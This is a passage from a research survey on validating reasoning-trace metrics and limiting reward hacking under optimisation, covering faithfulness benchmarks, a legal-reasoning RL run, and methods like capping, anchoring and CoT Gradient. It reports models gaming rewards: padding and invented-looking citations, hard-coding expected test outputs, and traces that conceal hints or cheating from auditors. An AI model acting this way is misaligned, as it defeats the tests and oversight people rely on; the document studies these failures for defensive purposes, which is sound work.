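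## Validating a metric and limiting divergence when it is optimised

Researchers noticed most of the failures described so far because they had planted the loophole themselves or held an answer key. A team that plans to reward a model for scoring well on a new reasoning metric often has neither a known loophole nor an answer key for the property it cares about. The team can still test the metric beforehand on cases where it knows the right verdict, repeat the test after some optimisation, and limit the harm a bad metric can do.

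### Giving a model a known reason

Faithfulness is the hardest target to validate against, because nobody can look up a model's real reasons. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) addresses this by editing models so that the reason for an answer is known. For example, the researchers edit one version of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. For the first version, a good metric should score this explanation higher than one saying she is a lawyer.

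A metric's diagnosticity is the probability that it scores the more faithful of two interpretations higher, measured as the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) introduced the term. Its interpretations were lists of how much each input word mattered, so random numbers could serve as the unfaithful ones. Random text makes no sense as an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava edit the model instead.

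They tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that depend on several facts. In the main experiments they edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt, and constructed the explanations to match the edits. The table shows results averaged over the four tasks. Choosing between the two explanations at random would score 0.5.

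| Metric | Sign of a faithful explanation | Qwen | Gemma | Lowest and highest of eight results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cutting the text short changes the answer's probability | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.286–0.752 |
| Filler text | Replacing the text with dots changes it | 0.581 | 0.392 | 0.266–0.824 |
| Inserted mistakes | A mistake in the text changes it | 0.523 | 0.493 | 0.405–0.599 |
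| Rewording | Rewording the text leaves it unchanged | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.509–0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, for reasoning before the answer | The same input words matter to the answer and the explanation | 0.477 | 0.646 | 0.318–0.939 |
| Simulatability | The explanation helps a second model predict the answer | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.005–0.077 |
| Counterfactual mention test | The explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000–0.000 |

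Rewording was the most consistent metric and was significantly better than chance in five of its eight results, but it picked the faithful explanation only about 55% of the time. Early answering and filler text worked well for fact checking with Qwen (0.752 and 0.824) but ranked most fact-checking pairs the wrong way round with Gemma (0.416 and 0.280). Someone who applied either metric to a third model would not know whether a higher score meant a more faithful explanation. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation cut off in mid-sentence may be so unlike a model's usual input that its answer changes for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

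The zeros in the last row look worse than they are because ties count as failures. A pair is correct only if the faithful explanation gets a strictly higher score. Most pairs probably tied, since the mention test gives a yes-or-no result and a random inserted word seldom changes the answer. If ties counted as half, a metric that always tied would score 0.5. Counting ties as failures also partly explains the paper's finding that continuous scores are better than binary ones (0.752 against 0.030 for early answering on Qwen's fact checks). Still, a metric that gives both explanations the same result doesn't help choose between them.

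The labels are reliable only if the edits worked, so Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in the analogies task. CC-SHAP's 0.939 comes from the analogies, and without that task its average for Gemma falls from 0.646 to 0.548. The task with several facts had only 200 questions, so a metric that was right 55% of the time could easily fail to reach statistical significance there.

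It is also somewhat unclear what the labels mean for reasoning that comes before an answer. If a model edited to encode that Rihanna is a researcher is given a trace that describes her as a lawyer, it may answer "No" because of the trace. The trace then contradicts the edited fact but did produce the answer, so a metric could reasonably score it as faithful.

Wang and colleagues relied on this kind of validation in *CASE*, choosing filler text and early answering as their main measures because Zaman and Srivastava had found them among the most reliable. In the February 2025 version of Zaman and Srivastava's study, Qwen's averages support that finding but Gemma's do not.

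### Traces that experts have labelled

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human judgement instead in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces by four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. They marked a trace as unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if its steps did not really connect the question to the answer. The experts' agreement was very high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But they reached it after discussing their disagreements, refining the categories and discarding cases they could not settle, so it does not show how often two independent readers would agree.

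A bigger limitation is that the experts saw only the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable and use visible signs, most often a skipped step, as a substitute for it. A model that has memorised the answer to the egg problem and writes a perfect derivation to go with it would show no such sign. The experts' labels are also partly related to whether the answer was correct. They judged 52% of the traces with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers.

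The researchers then used F1 to compare ways of detecting the unfaithful traces. A language model that judged the whole trace did best, averaging 0.62 over the 16 combinations of model and task. It averaged 0.72 on traces by the two open models and 0.52 on those by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing averaged 0.32, but that is a weak baseline because about a third of the traces were unfaithful, so flagging every trace would give an F1 of about 0.49 on the whole collection. None of the tests that alter the trace or the question averaged more than 0.45. Inserting mistakes did work in algebra, scoring 0.67 for Llama and 0.59 for Qwen, compared with about 0.36 and 0.41 for flagging every trace.

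The judge has a built-in advantage because it is given the same text as the experts and checks for the same kinds of fault. A second judge, which checked individual steps for errors, averaged 0.55, lower than the first judge but better than any test based on edits. A grader could therefore recover much of the human label from validity alone.

### Two validations that disagree

Three metrics appear in both studies, and both studies tested them on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives unweighted averages over each study's four tasks.

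| Metric | Diagnosticity on edited models | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.560 | 0.33 |
| Early answering | 0.553 | 0.40 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.523 | 0.47 |
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.40 |

The two studies rank the three metrics in opposite orders. This does not prove that the validations conflict, because a reversal would happen by chance one time in six, the gaps in the first column are small, and the questions were different. But it gives no reason to expect a metric that passes one validation to pass the other.

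For faithfulness, edited models deserve more weight if the edits worked, because their labels come from a known change to the model. Human labels are better suited to validity, which a competent reader can judge from the text. In both cases, the metrics' results varied so much between models and tasks that teams should validate a metric on the model and kind of problem they plan to use it on.

### Validation after optimisation

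These tests use text that models write when nobody is optimising the metric, but training against the metric changes that text. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, rewording barely affected a grader's scores for ordinary solutions but removed much of the reward that a trained model had gained. A team therefore has to repeat the validation on outputs from a model trained against the metric.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how a diagnostic can fail in that second test. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The reward was a weighted sum of three surface features:

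reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature was measured in standard deviations above or below the original model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. Correctness had no effect on the reward. The table gives results on 320 test questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer (%) | 90.0 | 10.9 |
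| Accuracy among those responses (%) | 55.6 | 65.7 |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Diagnostic score for looking lawyerly (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell on every task because the model mostly stopped giving an answer. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but responses were limited to 256 tokens and the trained model usually reached that limit. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of tokens, though a test with a higher limit would settle it. The 65.7% accuracy is based on about 35 answers, and the study covers one model and one training run. The study is good evidence of reward hacking but provides little evidence about whether the model became worse at legal reasoning.

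The diagnostic was meant to detect responses that looked lawyerly, whether or not they were correct. It combined the same three features as the reward, and length mostly determined its score. In a check on 84 questions after training, nearly all the responses scored about 0.99 and nearly all were wrong, so the diagnostic could no longer distinguish the few good responses from the rest. The rise in its score was a useful warning only to someone who already knew that a high score was a bad sign.

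Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the proxy it monitors, meaning that it must rest on evidence that training does not reward. Several results in earlier sections do not meet this condition. Akter and colleagues trained a model to change its answers after edits and then reported how often edits changed its answers. Wang and colleagues trained on questions paired with traces that led to a different answer, and one of their additional measures tests whether the model's answer follows such a trace when it is swapped in. These measures confirm that training worked as intended, but they are weak evidence that the traces became more faithful in any other sense.

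A check can be independent of the reward and still be too weak. The reward only counted citations, while Sahoo and Shenk also tested whether they had a plausible form. All 12 case names found in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions passed this test, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only a search of a case database could show whether such cases exist.

This failure was also easy to prevent. The correlation between the reward and correctness stayed close to zero throughout training, so the reward was probably never a useful proxy, and comparing it with the answer key beforehand could have ruled it out. Failures are harder to prevent with metrics such as confidence, which track correctness until training begins.

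### Capping the proxy's share of the reward

A cap limits how much reward a model can get from the proxy, so that past some point it can increase its reward only by doing better on the main task. Anwar and colleagues capped their mutual information reward, and a small model collapsed when they set the cap too high.

The cap has to take effect before optimisation causes another failure. In the legal experiment, extra length earned reward up to about 308 words, but the 256-token limit left room for only about 200, so the model hit the limit before the cap took effect. Sahoo and Shenk recommend setting the cap below the length that fits and prompting the model to give its answer first, but they tested neither.

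GRPO can also undo a cap, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and the proxy adds at most 0.1 to the reward. Four attempts earn the full 0.1 and four earn no bonus. Their rewards lie 0.05 above or below the group's average, and the standard deviation is also 0.05, so their advantages are +1 and −1. A cap of 0.001 would give the same advantages. The cap prevents a wrong answer with a high proxy score from beating a right one, but it does not weaken the pressure to score well on the proxy among equally correct attempts. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would keep the advantages at ±0.05. Any cap that works also reduces the influence of a good metric.

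### Stopping early

Early stopping saves the checkpoint at which the target was highest. It requires a separate measure of the target during training, because the reward does not show when the target starts to fall. A fixed stopping point chosen in advance is a poor substitute. In the small environments that Karwowski and colleagues studied, the normalised drop height was zero in about four cases out of five, so in those cases stopping early could only have lowered the target.

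Sometimes optimisation produces no early gain in accuracy to preserve. Sahoo and Shenk tested their model after 15, 30 and 45 of its 476 updates. Accuracy on 84 questions was 50.0%, 44.0% and 33.3%, while the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at update 45, so a limit on KL divergence would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the decline. With 84 questions the standard error is more than 5 points, so the first fall could be chance, though the whole fall of 17 points is harder to attribute to chance.

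When a team frequently checks saved versions of a model on the same test questions and picks the one with the highest score, part of that score is due to luck. The team therefore needs a second set of questions for the final measurement.

### Combining graders

Gehrmann argues that diverse reward signals can ease the problems of optimising a single objective. He says early text-generation researchers added hand-written rewards, or mixed in the ordinary training objective, to keep their models from exploiting word-overlap metrics.

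How much this helps depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the best of 100 answers had an expected quality of 1.77 when quality and grader error both had a variance of 1. Averaging four graders with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises the expected quality to 2.24. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the averaged error is 0.625 and the expected quality is 1.97. If all four graders make identical errors, the expected quality stays at 1.77.

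Learned graders probably share many errors. Several of the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested as judges accepted the same empty openers. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a judge, a program that runs tests and a database search, is more promising than using several judges that read the same text. The calculation also covers only selection among finished answers, whereas training can push a model towards outputs that all the graders overrate.

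### Anchoring the reward to verified answers

The most direct protection is to make part of the reward depend on a checked answer, so that an empty response earns nothing from that part. Methods that grade the steps only among correct solutions also prevent a wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one.

The effect of anchoring the metric to correctness depends on the size of the bonus. On Sahoo and Shenk's scale, a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. A correctness bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 before a short correct answer outscored a long evasive one. A smaller bonus would still reward the model for adding a correct answer to whatever it would otherwise write.

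That reason can be very weak if the penalty for a wrong answer is as large as the reward for a right one. Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. At the original model's accuracy of 55.6%, answering scores 0.556 − 0.444 = 0.11 on average, multiplied by the anchor's weight. At 50%, the accuracy of guessing, the average is zero, so the model has no incentive to answer until it can do better than that. A penalty for leaving out the answer avoids this problem and needs no answer key, but a model can escape it by guessing. Both fixes are still proposals.

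An anchor also restricts training to problems with checkable answers, and it brings in the weaknesses of final-answer accuracy.

### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

All of these methods adjust the reward, but Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from it. The model still writes its answers, a program rewards the correct ones, and GRPO computes the advantages as usual. Jia and colleagues change the last step, where the advantages are used to update the model's weights. The change is meant to stop training from strengthening a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer.

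| Method | Change during the update | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens cannot attend to the prompt | Rules out a common fast implementation of attention; extra time and memory grow with the square of the text's length |
| Gradient mask | The answer's tokens attend to the prompt normally, but the learning signal does not pass through those connections | Same as the update mask |
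| CoT Gradient | Only the tokens of the reasoning trace contribute directly to the change in the weights | Some extra computation; works with fast attention |
| FACT | A small disturbance, chosen to do the most harm, alters the model's internal representation of the prompt | An extra step to compute the disturbance |

The first experiment used arithmetic problems with a hint from "a Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, a 1-billion-parameter model increasingly followed the hint even when it was wrong, and its traces seldom contained the hinted number. All four methods made the number appear in the trace much more often. CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy on problems with a wrong hint. Overall accuracy stayed near 75% for most methods, so measuring it alone would not have revealed these changes.

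Counting traces that contain the hinted number can overstate openness. When a model follows a wrong hint, the hinted number is its answer, so any trace that states the answer contains the number, even if it doesn't mention the professor. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the number, either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change moved the answer. Their score is (T − P)/(T + P), where T is the shift after a change to the trace and P is the shift after a change to the prompt. For example, if T is 0.6 nats and P is 0.2 nats, the score is 0.5. The score fell further below zero as ordinary training went on, but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient. This score is stronger evidence than the count because it measures what influences the answer.

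In the second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. None of the methods stopped this cheating. With every method, nearly all the visible tests passed, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the traces reveal the cheating far more often, but traces from the gradient mask hid the table almost as consistently as those from ordinary training. The pattern was the same for models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

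Here too the measure favours copying. A trace counted as open if it contained the code for the table. That code also appears in the final program, so an auditor who read the program would find it without the trace. A judge that looked for any admission of the shortcut gave similar results. The finding would matter more for a shortcut that is not visible in the final answer.

The third experiment is the best test of generalisation. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only when they tested it. They left out the two masks, which needed too much compute for such long responses. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the one trained with ordinary GRPO and followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed a hint, it continued to acknowledge the hint in its traces, whereas the GRPO-trained model did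 so less and less.

The gradient-based faithfulness scores from the same paper also improved in all three experiments. They deserve less weight because they measure the routes from prompt and trace to answer, which these methods act on directly, and because they were validated on only one pair of models.

### Keeping some metrics out of training

Jia and colleagues use no faithfulness metric in the reward, so training does not select traces for scoring well on one. A team can get the same benefit with any reward by using some metrics only for checks. For reasoning traces, the strictest version is to show automated graders only the final answer, so that no reward depends on how the trace looks.

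Leaving a trace unrewarded does not keep it informative. In Jia and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs, the reward depended only on the answer or the visible tests, yet the traces became less open about hints and almost never revealed the tables. Because the reward did not favour disclosure, disclosure could disappear without any pressure to hide. Penalising traces that reveal cheating is worse, as Anwar and colleagues found when their monitor collapsed. In practice, the choice is often between a trace that drifts and one that the model has learned to shape for its grader. The drifting trace is safer for an auditor because the checks can still detect the drift.

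Reserved metrics also become less reliable with repeated use. If a team changes its training recipe whenever a reserved metric looks bad, and keeps the recipe that looks best, it is optimising the metric by selection. Reserving a metric also means giving up any improvement it could have brought as a reward. For example, the mutual information reward greatly reduced cheating in Anwar and colleagues' experiments.

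### A protocol for a new reward

A researcher who is about to reward a new reasoning metric could proceed as follows.

1. Name the target, then write some outputs that ought to score badly: an empty opener, a copy of the question, a padded solution, and a trace that consists only of the answer. If any of them outscores a good trace, change the metric before going further.
2. Build pairs of traces whose correct order is known, using the model that is going to be trained, and count ties separately. With 200 pairs, a metric has to rank about 57% correctly to be distinguishable from chance, and with 1,000 pairs about 53%.
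3. Compare traces for the same question, to make sure that the metric is not just measuring how hard the question is or how long the trace is.
4. Choose a check that uses different evidence from the reward, and keep it out of both training and the choice of checkpoints.
5. Use the metric to pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 outputs, and have people or a reliable program assess the winners. If the target falls as the number grows, training will probably make things worse.
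6. Train a small model on the metric, then repeat the second step on its outputs. Run the same training without the metric, and once with a random reward, to see how much the metric itself contributes.
7. In the full run, anchor the reward to verified answers where they exist, keep the metric's share smaller than the gap between a right and a wrong answer, and check whether the training algorithm rescales that share.
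8. Decide in advance what result on the independent check will end the run, and measure the final model on questions that played no part in that decision.
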